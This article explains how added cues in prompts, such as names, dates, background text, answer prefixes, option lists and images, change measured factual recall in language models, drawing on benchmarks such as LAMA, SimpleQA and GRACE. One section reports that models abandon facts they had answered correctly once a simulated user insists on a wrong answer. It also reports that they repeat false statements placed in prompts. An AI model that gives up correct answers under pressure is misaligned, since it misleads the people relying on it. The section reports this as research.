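# How prompt detail and images affect measured factual recall in language models

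## Factual recall tests and the kinds of cue a prompt can add

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes each continuation from its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training on a very large body of writing sets these numbers and stores a good deal of factual information in them. Factual recall means producing a fact from the parameters alone, without documents or search tools. Researchers measure it with closed-book tests, in which the model gets only a question and a grader compares its answer with a reference answer.

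The score on such a test changes with the wording of the prompt, sometimes by a lot. A cue is any text or image added to the prompt that could help the model reach the answer, such as a name, a date, a paragraph of background or the first few letters of the answer. Adding one can turn a wrong response into a right one. This gain is hard to interpret because the model may have already stored the fact and needed a better question to recall it, or the cue may have just made the right answer easy to guess.

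### How a closed-book test works

A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used such triples to build LAMA ("Language Model Analysis"), an early test of what language models store. For each relation, they wrote one fill-in-the-blank template by hand, then put in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked the words of a fixed vocabulary for the blank. A fact counted as known if the right word ranked first, and the share of facts counted as known is the "precision at one". The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations from the Wikidata knowledge base, with at most 1,000 facts each. On that part, BERT-base (110 million parameters) scored 31.1% and BERT-large (340 million) scored 32.3%.

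The ranking comes from next-token probabilities. Models work on tokens, chunks of text that can be a whole word, a few characters or a single character, depending on how the particular model's tokenizer splits the text. A model that writes from left to right assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, given the prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer of $L$ tokens is the product of the steps:

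$$P(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Every later token depends on the first one, so a wrong start tends to produce a wrong answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Either way, the output shows only the chosen tokens and not how the model ranked the alternatives. On LAMA's Wikidata part, BERT ranked the right word first about a third of the time, but Petroni and colleagues found it in the top ten in around 60% of cases and in the top 100 in 80%.

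LAMA allowed only one-token answers, because longer answers require extra decoding settings that would have made models harder to compare. Unlike current chat models, BERT fills a gap using the text on both sides. LAMA is now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use it as a quick check. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), for example, used it to confirm that models trained on anonymised text had learned few facts. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% after that training, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart.

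Newer tests mostly use ordinary questions that the model answers in its own words. Some generate the questions from templates, a method LAMA also used. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) includes one such set because uniform phrasing helps distinguish difficulty parsing a question from difficulty recalling a fact.

Free answers are harder to grade. A string match compares the response with the reference answer and any listed aliases, so it will reject "August 14th, 1991" if the list has only "14 August 1991". *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) therefore uses a judge model, a second language model that takes the question, the reference answers and the response, and checks whether the response matches the reference answers in meaning. Judge models are now common, and checks of their grading are fairly reassuring. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues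 (2024) read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on two.

A judge might grade a cued response too leniently because it opens with the right letters. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, checked for this on a multilingual test. Their judge agreed with author-verified labels on 93% of sampled responses, and most of its errors were rejections of correct cued answers, so it probably understated the cue's effect. Scoring by string matching also reproduced the gains.

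### Accuracy and coverage

A model can also decline to answer. SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short questions that Wei and colleagues introduced, has three grades for this reason: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last grade covers more than refusals. In the grading prompt of *Cortex* (2026), which still uses the same scheme, it includes answers too vague to make a factual claim. If $C$, $I$ and $N$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, three measures follow:

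$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+I+N} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{C+I}{C+I+N} \qquad \text{accuracy on attempted questions} = \frac{C}{C+I}$$

Overall accuracy is the product of the other two. A cue can therefore raise it by making the model more willing to answer, by making its answers better, or both, and the headline figure alone does not distinguish these. (In LAMA the problem never arose. BERT always had a top-ranked word, so coverage was 100% by construction.)

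The difference can reverse a ranking. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models on 2,104 closed-book questions and reported a "hedging rate", the share of questions not attempted. GPT-5 mini had an overall accuracy of 16.0%, about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 30.6%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 5.1%. On attempted questions GPT-5 mini was well ahead, at 49.6% against 32.3%. (The image-based part of the same suite also reports a "coverage" score, which there means that a response includes the essential facts, a different thing altogether.)

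None of these percentages estimates the share of all facts that a model holds, because both question sets were made hard on purpose. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all failed. Tests like these can show how the same model's results differ between two prompts on the same questions.

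Recall scores also depend on how many answers are sampled and how many must be correct. *Thinking to Recall* scores models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, which can only go up as $k$ grows. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They sample eight responses to each question and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model that gives one correct answer in eight gradable responses succeeds under pass@8 but fails under the majority rule.

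### One fact and seven prompts

According to a Wikipedia passage that Calderon and colleagues use to illustrate WikiProfile, their benchmark, the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club on 14 August 1991. A tester who wants the name of the club could ask for it in any of these ways:

| Prompt | Cue | What the cue does |
|---|---|---|
| At which club did the band play their first gig? | None | |
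| At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | Name | Identifies the entity |
| At which club did Oasis play their first gig, on 14 August 1991? | Name and date | Also pins down which fact the question is about |
| The passage about Oasis, cut off just before the club's name | Surrounding text | Restores the context of learning |
| The question with the name Oasis, plus an answer that already begins "Board" | First token of the answer | Reveals part of the answer |
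| The question with the name Oasis, plus four clubs to choose from | List of options | Reveals the answer among wrong ones |
| At which club did the band in this photograph play their first gig? | Picture in place of the name | Identifies the entity by sight |

The prompts differ in specificity, meaning how far they narrow down the entity, the fact in question and the possible answers. A prompt needs some specificity to test recall at all. Nobody could answer the first prompt, so a model's failure on it is not evidence about which facts the model has stored. Test writers often face milder versions of this problem. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so Wei and colleagues made their question writers specify "which city" or "which company". A question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify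 the season.

The date in the third prompt is a different kind of cue. The question already has a single answer without it, since Oasis had only one first gig, but the date may make the prompt more similar to the training sentences that state the fact. It also gives the model another detail to associate with a club, whether or not the model has stored this event. The direction of the question matters as well. Calderon and colleagues define the subject as the entity that comes first in the source text and the object as the one that comes later. A direct question asks for the object, while a reverse question asks for the subject, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" There, Oasis is the answer, so the name can't serve as a cue.

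The passage gives the model text much like what it probably saw in training, up to the point where the answer would come, without including the answer anywhere. It also identifies the band and narrows down the event, so a gain from the passage could come from any of these functions. The table sorts what cues do into four functions, and a single cue often has more than one.

The first-token cue goes further by giving the model part of the answer. The tester writes the answer's first token at the start of the model's response (called "prefilling") and lets the model continue. How much this reveals depends on the tokenizer. If "Boardwalk" splits into "Board" and "walk", the model still has to produce "walk". If the whole word is one token, the cue is the answer, so Sok and colleagues exclude one-token answers, about a tenth of their English questions, from their headline results. If the reference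 answer is "The Boardwalk", the first token may be "The", which reveals very little. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter.

A list of options contains the complete answer, so the task becomes recognition, which means picking out or confirming a correct answer given in the prompt. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Cheng and colleagues exclude yes/no questions from their closed-book test for much the same reason.

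The photograph is the same kind of cue as the name, because both identify the entity. A question can refer to Oasis by name (a textual reference) or by pointing to a picture of the band without naming it (a visual reference). Only a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, can handle a visual reference. The band may be harder to identify from a picture than from its name, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model did not recognise the band or that it did but could not recall the club. A picture can also add information that the name lacks, such as a venue sign behind the stage.

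### The lower-bound argument

If the wording matters this much, a wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Petroni and colleagues noted that other wordings did better than their own templates for some relations and worse for others, so LAMA measured a lower bound on what models know. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explored this further, with examples such as DirectX, which is Microsoft software. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 35%, and Microsoft second, with 11%. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first.

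"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" describes two ways to find better prompts automatically. The first searches Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keeps the words that connect them. The second paraphrases prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. The best prompts for each relation were then identified using a separate set of facts that did not overlap with the test. On LAMA's Wikidata part, the best single prompt per relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6%. Some individual relations improved much more. For a person's religion, "x who converted to y" beat the manual prompt "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 percentage points, and for an athlete's position, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 points.

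Let $K$ be the set of test facts that the model holds and $S(t)$ the set it gets right with prompt $t$. If every right answer comes from a fact the model holds, then $S(t) \subseteq K$ for every prompt. Each score is then a lower bound on how many of the facts the model holds, and the highest score is the closest estimate. Without this condition, a failed prompt still does not show that the model lacks the fact, but a score can be too high, so the highest score may not be the closest estimate.

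The condition may not hold for LAMA. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might answer correctly because certain subjects and objects often occur together in text, without having understood the sentences that state the fact. Some relations also have one very common answer. For example, more than half of the native languages in the test are French. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ignoring the subject and always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%, not far below BERT's 31.1%.

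They therefore also computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that French counts no more than any other language. On this measure, the constant guess's score falls to 2.2%. BERT-base's improvement also shrinks, from 8.5 points to 3.8 (22.8% to 26.6%). This may be partly because they had tuned the prompt weights for the ordinary score, but it is also what one would expect if some prompts had indicated which answers are common. However, their combined prompts still clearly beat the manual ones on a harder version of LAMA that excludes facts guessable from the names alone, so guessing from names can't explain the whole gain.

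Their most generous count credits BERT-base with a fact if any one of the prompts produces the right answer, and it comes to 52.6%. Dozens of prompts per relation also give the model dozens of chances to be right by luck, and the count doesn't distinguish a fact the model could recall only with a suitable prompt from a common answer that happened to be right on one of many tries. On the lower-bound reading, 52.6% is the best of the estimates, but that reading assumes that a higher score is always closer to what the model holds, so it can't settle whether this is true.

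## What added names, dates and context do to accuracy and coverage

Extra detail in a question can help or harm recall. It can harm recall because a detail that fits the right answer often fits some wrong ones too, and because a model may use anything in the prompt, including mistakes. No study appears to have added names, dates and pictures separately to the same set of facts. The evidence on each kind of cue comes from different questions and mostly different models, so nobody can yet rank the cues by the size of their effect.

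### Names and aliases

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested names as cues by keeping each fact the same and changing only what the question called the entity. They used Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 15,888 pairs of questions about 14,672 facts. One question in each pair uses the title of the Wikipedia article, and the other uses an alias, an abbreviation, a spelling variant or a common error. They put the pairs to 13 models and counted how often a model answered only one question in a pair correctly.

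Pythia-12B, an older open model, answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. Across the 13 models, differences in punctuation, capitals or accents seldom changed the result. Aliases and abbreviations changed it more often, and initialisms such as NYT were especially unreliable. Long versions of a name mostly gave the same result as the usual name, possibly because they contain parts of the usual name.

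Some flips went the other way. Pythia-12B wrongly answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. A single case like this is weak evidence, because there are few sports to guess from and soccer is a good guess for a Spanish player under either name. The differences between the categories are harder to attribute to luck, and they were much the same with a second wording of every question.

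These flips raise the question of whether a model stores a fact once for the entity or separately for each name. For models whose training text is public, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each entity appears under any name and how often it appears under the name used in the question. They then calculated each count's partial correlation with accuracy, which controls for the other count. For Pythia-12B, this was 0.14 for the entity count and 0.07 for the name count. For questions that used the article title, the title count had almost no partial correlation with accuracy (−0.01), while the entity count had one of 0.15. Training text that uses one name therefore seems to help with questions that use another, but not completely. The correlations are small, and the analysis covers only about 4,300 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the rest had no matched mention in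 the counted text.

An alias is a weaker cue than it seems, even though it identifies the entity just as well to anyone who knows the alias. A test that uses only article titles will miss some facts that the model can produce under another name, much as a test with one template misses facts that the model can produce with a different template.

### Dates, places and occupations

Some questions, such as "Who was president of France in 2010?", need a date to have a single answer. The question about Oasis's first gig has a single answer even without a date, so adding one can help only through its association with the answer.

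The form of the date seems to matter as much as its content. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) compared questions that gave a year, such as 2019, with versions that said "5 years ago". All the models could work out the year when asked directly, but performance still dropped with the relative wording, by 28–41% in several of them. The comparison doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations. The year may help mainly as a string of digits that also appears near the answer in the training text, or calculating the year and recalling the fact in one go may be harder than doing either alone.

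A more precise date isn't necessarily a better cue either. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) introduced TimeStress, a dataset that pairs well-known past facts with right and wrong dates. The dates vary in precision, from a year to an exact day, and in how far they fall from the period when the fact was true. Models were poor at telling right dates from wrong ones and made errors that a person would not. Exact days may be harder because far fewer training sentences contain "14 August 1991" than "1991". Neither result covers the simplest case, adding a correct date to a question that already has a single answer.

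Places and occupations mostly distinguish people who share a name. "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist" excludes the basketball player. They also make some answers more likely even if the person never appeared in the model's training data, since a computer scientist probably works at a university. But a true detail can point to the wrong person. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz question about Alice Walker that mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about a local author, Zora Neale Hurston. Human players answered correctly, but GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". The place was correct, but Eatonville is much more strongly associated with Hurston than with Walker.

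### Ambiguous questions and the level of detail in the answer

Much of what looks like forgetting may be due to underspecified questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions in four popular test sets as fully specified or underspecified. It classified 16% of TriviaQA questions and 53% of FRAMES questions as underspecified, though it was only 77% accurate on a small expert-checked set. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions, and tested each model on the other's rewrites without supporting documents. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the response and the reference answer.

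| Question set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Results improved in seven of the eight comparisons. But the rewriting model was given the reference answer, so Huang and colleagues call the gains an upper bound. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers. That check catches questions that repeat the answer's wording, but not a description such as "the club owned by a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family", which identifies Manchester City without naming it.

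The reference answer to the question in the paper's title is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. GPT-4o may well have given the better answer to the original question, because Leicester have played in the Championship, the second tier of English football, in recent seasons and Manchester City have not. Rewriting such a question to fit its reference answer raises the score without improving the model's recall. The gains in the table probably combine these repairs with leaks and some real improvement in recall, in unknown proportions.

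A prompt can also specify how detailed the answer should be. Both "Ontario" and "Canada" correctly complete "Toronto is located in ___". Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, found that the fill-in-the-blank models of the time had only a slight preference for the more specific answer, and that changing the prompt could strengthen it. Asking for the province, or for the day rather than just the year, prevents a model from losing marks for a true answer at the wrong level of detail.

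Asking for a more precise answer changes which fact is tested. Anyone who can give the exact day of Oasis's first gig can also give the year, but someone who knows the year may not know the day. The facts a model gets right at the finer level should therefore be a subset of those it gets right at the coarser one. A model that would correctly answer "1991" may invent a date or refuse when asked for the day. A lower score then shows that the question got harder, and is weak evidence of whether the extra instruction helped or hurt recall.

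### Clues added one at a time

The experiments discussed so far compare two versions of a question. Quizbowl, a trivia game for teams, instead adds clues one at a time. As *Quizbowl* (2019) explains, a moderator reads clues about a single answer, from obscure to obvious, and players may interrupt to answer at any point, so a team that knows more can answer sooner.

GRACE adapts the game to language models. Each of its 243 questions has at least five sentences, and each sentence is supposed to identify the answer by itself. In principle, then, later clues add better-known associations rather than resolve ambiguity. Sung and colleagues collected guesses from each model as each question progressed. Accuracy rose as clues accumulated, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed under 50% until at least 90% of the clues were visible. Models did best when a clue contained a distinctive proper noun, such as the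 neighbourhood of Midwood in a question about Brooklyn, and badly when it described something without naming it, such as a piece by Ravel.

The rise is that steep partly because the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and were told to keep it wrong until the last two sentences. On an earlier set of quizbowl questions, written with a weaker adversary, GPT-4 reached 80% after 60% of the clues. The prompts also included similar questions and answers from other quiz sets, so this wasn't quite a closed-book test. GRACE is good evidence that a recognisable name helps more than several sentences of description, but it isn't a good guide to how much detail a typical question needs.

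More hints don't always improve accuracy. *TriviaHG* (2024) used Microsoft's Copilot to write ten hints for each trivia question, with instructions not to include the answer, though it sometimes did. The dataset scores hints by "convergence", roughly how many candidate answers a hint eliminates. In *Exploring Hint Generation Approaches in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), LLaMA-7b answered questions with two, five, seven or ten generated hints. Its accuracy on one set was 51.6%, 50.9%, 52.1% and 52.2%, respectively. Putting the hints with the highest convergence first made little difference. Two hints may already have contained most of what this small and now very old model could use, though the comparison can't show how much those two improved accuracy.

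The one study that varies specificity in three even steps, Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, tested 30 reasoning tasks and not factual recall.

### More attempts and more errors

In a hypothetical test, a model answers the same 100 questions twice, once as written and once with a date added.

| | Bare prompt | Dated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 50 | 80 |
| Correct | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
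| Coverage | 50% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 50% |

Adding dates produced ten more correct answers and twenty more wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy by ten points and lowered accuracy on attempted questions by ten. Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong one loses $p$ points, the bare prompt scores $30 - 20p$ and the dated prompt $40 - 40p$. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the dates help only if a wrong answer loses less than half a point.

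The totals also don't show what happened to individual questions. The model may have kept all its earlier answers and got 10 of the 30 new ones right. Or it may have got 20 of the new ones right and 10 wrong that it had right before, which would mean the date is a strong cue for some facts and a distraction for others. The tester has to compare the results from the two prompts question by question to find out which happened.

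To further test whether the dates improved recall, the tester can repeat the questions without dates and instruct the model to answer every one. If the model now gets the ten extra facts right, it could already recall them without the dates, which had only made it more likely to attempt an answer.

GRACE comes closest to measuring how added detail affects coverage, because it records a model's guess at each point in a question and whether the model would have interrupted with it. A model "buzzes" when the average probability of the tokens in its guess passes a fixed threshold. Models buzzed less than 45% of the time even when their guess was right, while people did so more than half the time on most questions. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to buzz on a correct guess and models became less likely. The added detail therefore improved the models' guesses without making them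 more confident in the correct ones. GPT-4 in particular buzzed too readily on wrong guesses early in the question. A threshold on token probabilities isn't the same as a chat model's decision to decline, so coverage in an ordinary question-and-answer test could behave differently.

### Topic frequency and what a cue can add

Whether a cue can help must also depend on how well the model learned the fact. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real, and a judge model rated its relevance. (The first author co-founded the service. His co-authors validated it without him, and it agreed with human raters 94%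 of the time.) For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (in billions, to judge from the fitted values) and $S$ the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for its frequency in the training data. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variance.

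At the bottom of the curve, models produce templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle, quality rises steadily with size and frequency, and at the top it levels off. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their rounded coefficients give closer to 33 trillion. Either would be far larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

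They used a single fixed prompt, so the formula has no term for cues. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cue added 1 to $z$, the quantity inside the sigmoid, which is the same increase the formula gives for a topic about 150 times as common. Quality of 0.50 would then rise to 0.73, quality of 0.05 only to 0.13, and quality of 0.95 to 0.98. Under this assumption, cues would help most with facts on the edge of recall and little with very rare ones. A large gain on a very rare topic would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had guessed from the cue.

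But the theory behind the formula allows for a different result. In that theory, recall depends on how strong the signal for one fact is relative to interference from all the others that share the same parameters. A cue that rules out some of those other facts might reduce the interference, which could help most with faintly stored facts. The data can't be used to tell which result is right, because a poor reference looks the same whether the model never stored the real one or stored it too weakly to produce it. (Calderon and colleagues try to separate these cases for popular and rare entities in WikiProfile.) Models also chose their own ten references, presumably the ones easiest to recall, so a question about one particular paper would be harder than these scores suggest. The scores also cover only references, and may not hold for other kinds of facts.

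### False and competing details

A false detail in a prompt can contradict what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated and extended an earlier experiment on this conflict with 31 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about what the capital is. They measured how often the model preferred the memorised answer, Warsaw, to the one in the prompt.

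The phrasing of the question had a large effect on the Qwen3 models. With the false sentence held fixed, Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases when the prompt used a plain "Q:" and "A:" format, and in 95.0% when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B the figures were 2.1% and 95.2%. The much older GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 points across the five phrasings. All the prompts were raw text without the usual chat formatting, so the 0.0% figure may not carry over to ordinary conversations with these models.

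Fouilhé and colleagues also tested each model without the false sentence. On capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time, so the zero above is not evidence of a missing fact. On book authors, GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right even without the false sentence, so when they repeated a false author, there was no sign that it had displaced a correct answer.

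Irrelevant text can shift the balance as well. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 29% of the time when the question came straight after it, but 93% of the time when 128 tokens about plant cells came in between. The same passage made many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models less likely to follow the false statement, by up to 39 points. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Most models also did so for frequently mentioned countries, though Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Adding background to a question may therefore change the score because of the length, position or style of the added text rather than its content.

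A false detail can also keep affecting a model's answers after the model has accepted it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only facts that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model, insisted on a particular wrong answer and finally appealed to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer for 300 of 313 facts. Whenever a model did this, the experimenters saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways.

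The more telling comparison repeats the final question for 46 of these failures and changes only the earlier conversation. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of the 46 correctly with the full history in place, and 42 when the history was cut to the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. It could therefore still recall most of these facts once the false detail was removed. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B failed this way about as often as Llama, on 62 of 67 facts, but answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. The exact counts also vary between runs, since an earlier run of Llama's full-history condition gave 7 correct answers out of 46.

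Not all incorrect responses after such a conversation repeat the false claim. Of the 126 responses with the full history in that earlier run, which covered five models, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, 36 were refusals or hedges and 2 were other errors. If refusals and hedges count as unattempted, coverage was 71%, overall accuracy 54% and accuracy on attempted questions 76%. Some of the damage therefore came from models refusing or hedging instead of giving an answer.

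The models gave the false answer less often when the history quoted the false detail as an unverified claim (13 cases) than when it stated the detail as a plain assertion (70 of 167 cases). Discarding the conversation is a less attractive remedy. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule under which a model that changed its answer had to answer again twice in fresh conversations, and the result was kept only if the two agreed. The rule removed the few false answers that had persisted, 2 in 200. It also discarded every true correction, and on a separate set of 200 genuine corrections the number of right answers fell from 163 to none.

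## How a cue can produce the right answer without the fact

The lower-bound argument assumes that every right answer comes from a fact the model holds. A prompt can break this assumption in at least four ways. Researchers developed a control for each between 2019 and 2021, mostly on BERT.

| What produces the answer | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the relation favours a common answer | "was born in" makes "London" likely for anyone | Remove the entity and see which answers stay likely |
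| The entity's name suggests an answer | An Italian-sounding name makes "Italian" a likely native language | Drop the questions whose names give the answer away |
| The cue contains or nearly contains the answer | "Apple Watch" in a question about its maker | Hide the answer wherever the cue states it |
| A prompt tuned on other facts has picked up which answers are frequent | The prompt returns "bishop" whoever the person is | Tune a prompt the same way on a model that has learned nothing |

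### Wording that favours a common answer

Prompt bias is the tendency of a prompt to favour certain answers whatever entity it names. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested BERT-large for it with a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA but makes every answer within a relation correct equally often. On average, the five most common correct answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts in LAMA and only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's answers were hardly more varied on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, though they should have been far more varied if they had followed the facts. Its five most frequent answers covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

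Cao and colleagues then removed the subject, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___", and recorded which answers BERT still assigned high probability for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these correlated above 0.6 with the answers BERT gave on WIKI-UNI when the prompt included the subject.

The same measurement casts doubt on the "better" prompts that Jiang and colleagues found. For the question of where someone worked, the manual template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, even though it is about birthplace. With the subject removed, the second template gives a distribution of answers much closer to LAMA's than the first does. Some of the other gains look more legitimate. For example, "x is y citizen" scored 0.0% and "x returned to y" scored 43.6%, probably because the first template calls for a word like "Norwegian" and the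 reference answer is "Norway".

Worked examples can help in this way too. When Cao and colleagues put ten example facts before each question, none of which contained the right answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mostly helped it identify which type of answer to give, such as a city. Among candidates of the right type, the right answer moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%, which is about what random shuffling would do.

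I doubt that prompt bias explains the whole drop on WIKI-UNI, though. Giving every answer equal weight means including more rare answers, and facts with rare answers may be harder to learn in the first place. In *NanoKnow* (2026), closed-book accuracy more than doubled between questions whose answers were rare in the training data and questions whose answers were frequent. (That result has the same ambiguity, since a frequent answer is also a better guess.)

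Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, counted how many right answers the bias produced, which a correlation between two distributions doesn't show. They removed the subject from the prompt and always gave the answer that the prompt then favoured. With the handwritten LAMA prompts, this prompt-only baseline scored 5.2%, against 37.1% for BERT-base with the subject in place. (BERT chose among answers of the right type, so it scored higher than in the original test.) On WIKI-UNI the baseline scored 1.1%. So for handwritten prompts, most right answers needed the subject, although they may have needed only its name.

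Prompt bias can also hide facts. When the prompt "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion" names no subject, BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%, and it also answered "Christian" when the subject was Albanians. Xu and colleagues subtracted the model's internal representation of the subject-free prompt from its representation of the full prompt, and the answer changed to "Muslim", the reference answer. This correction lowered accuracy on LAMA from 37.1% to 32.4% and raised it on WIKI-UNI from 20.0% to 24.2%. For Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that generates text from left to right, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on LAMA and rose by 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a current frontier model.

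### Names that suggest an answer

Removing the subject from a prompt also removes any clues in its name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Someone who knew nothing about either man would do as well by guessing from their names.

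LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a harder version of LAMA made with two filters. The first deletes every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the fact that Apple makes the Apple Watch. This removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applies to people's names. For Jean Marais, it prompts BERT for the language, country or city where "Jean" is a common name, does the same for "Marais", and deletes the fact if the right answer is among the top three for either name. This removes more than half of the facts about nationality and native language.

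BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. Most of the drop came from removing names that contain the answer, rather than names that sound like it. But these are averages over all relations, and the second filter applies only to a few relations about people. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced each name with a vector for the entity itself, learned from Wikipedia. It scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after, which suggests that the remaining questions weren't simply harder.

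Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied how this kind of association affects a model's confidence. They trained small models on text about 10,000 invented people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise it was random. They also trained the models to say "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models refused less often when asked about people they had never seen, and recalled less about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

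Wang and colleagues could not adjust the strength of an association in the training data of existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they used an indirect measure. They asked each SimpleQA question ten times and measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question and those that mention the entities in the model's usual answer. Where the overlap was larger, models repeated the same answer more often and rated their confidence higher, even when the answer was wrong. Overlap is an imperfect measure of misleading associations, because real facts also put two entities in the same article. Still, the result is a problem for tests that rely on repetition, because the majority rule that Calderon and colleagues use will remove lucky guesses but not a guess that the model makes every time.

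Readers also can't tell from an answer's tone that the model guessed. Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) left out the detail that identifies their subject, so a model had to guess it to answer. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, so many were right. A hedge appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

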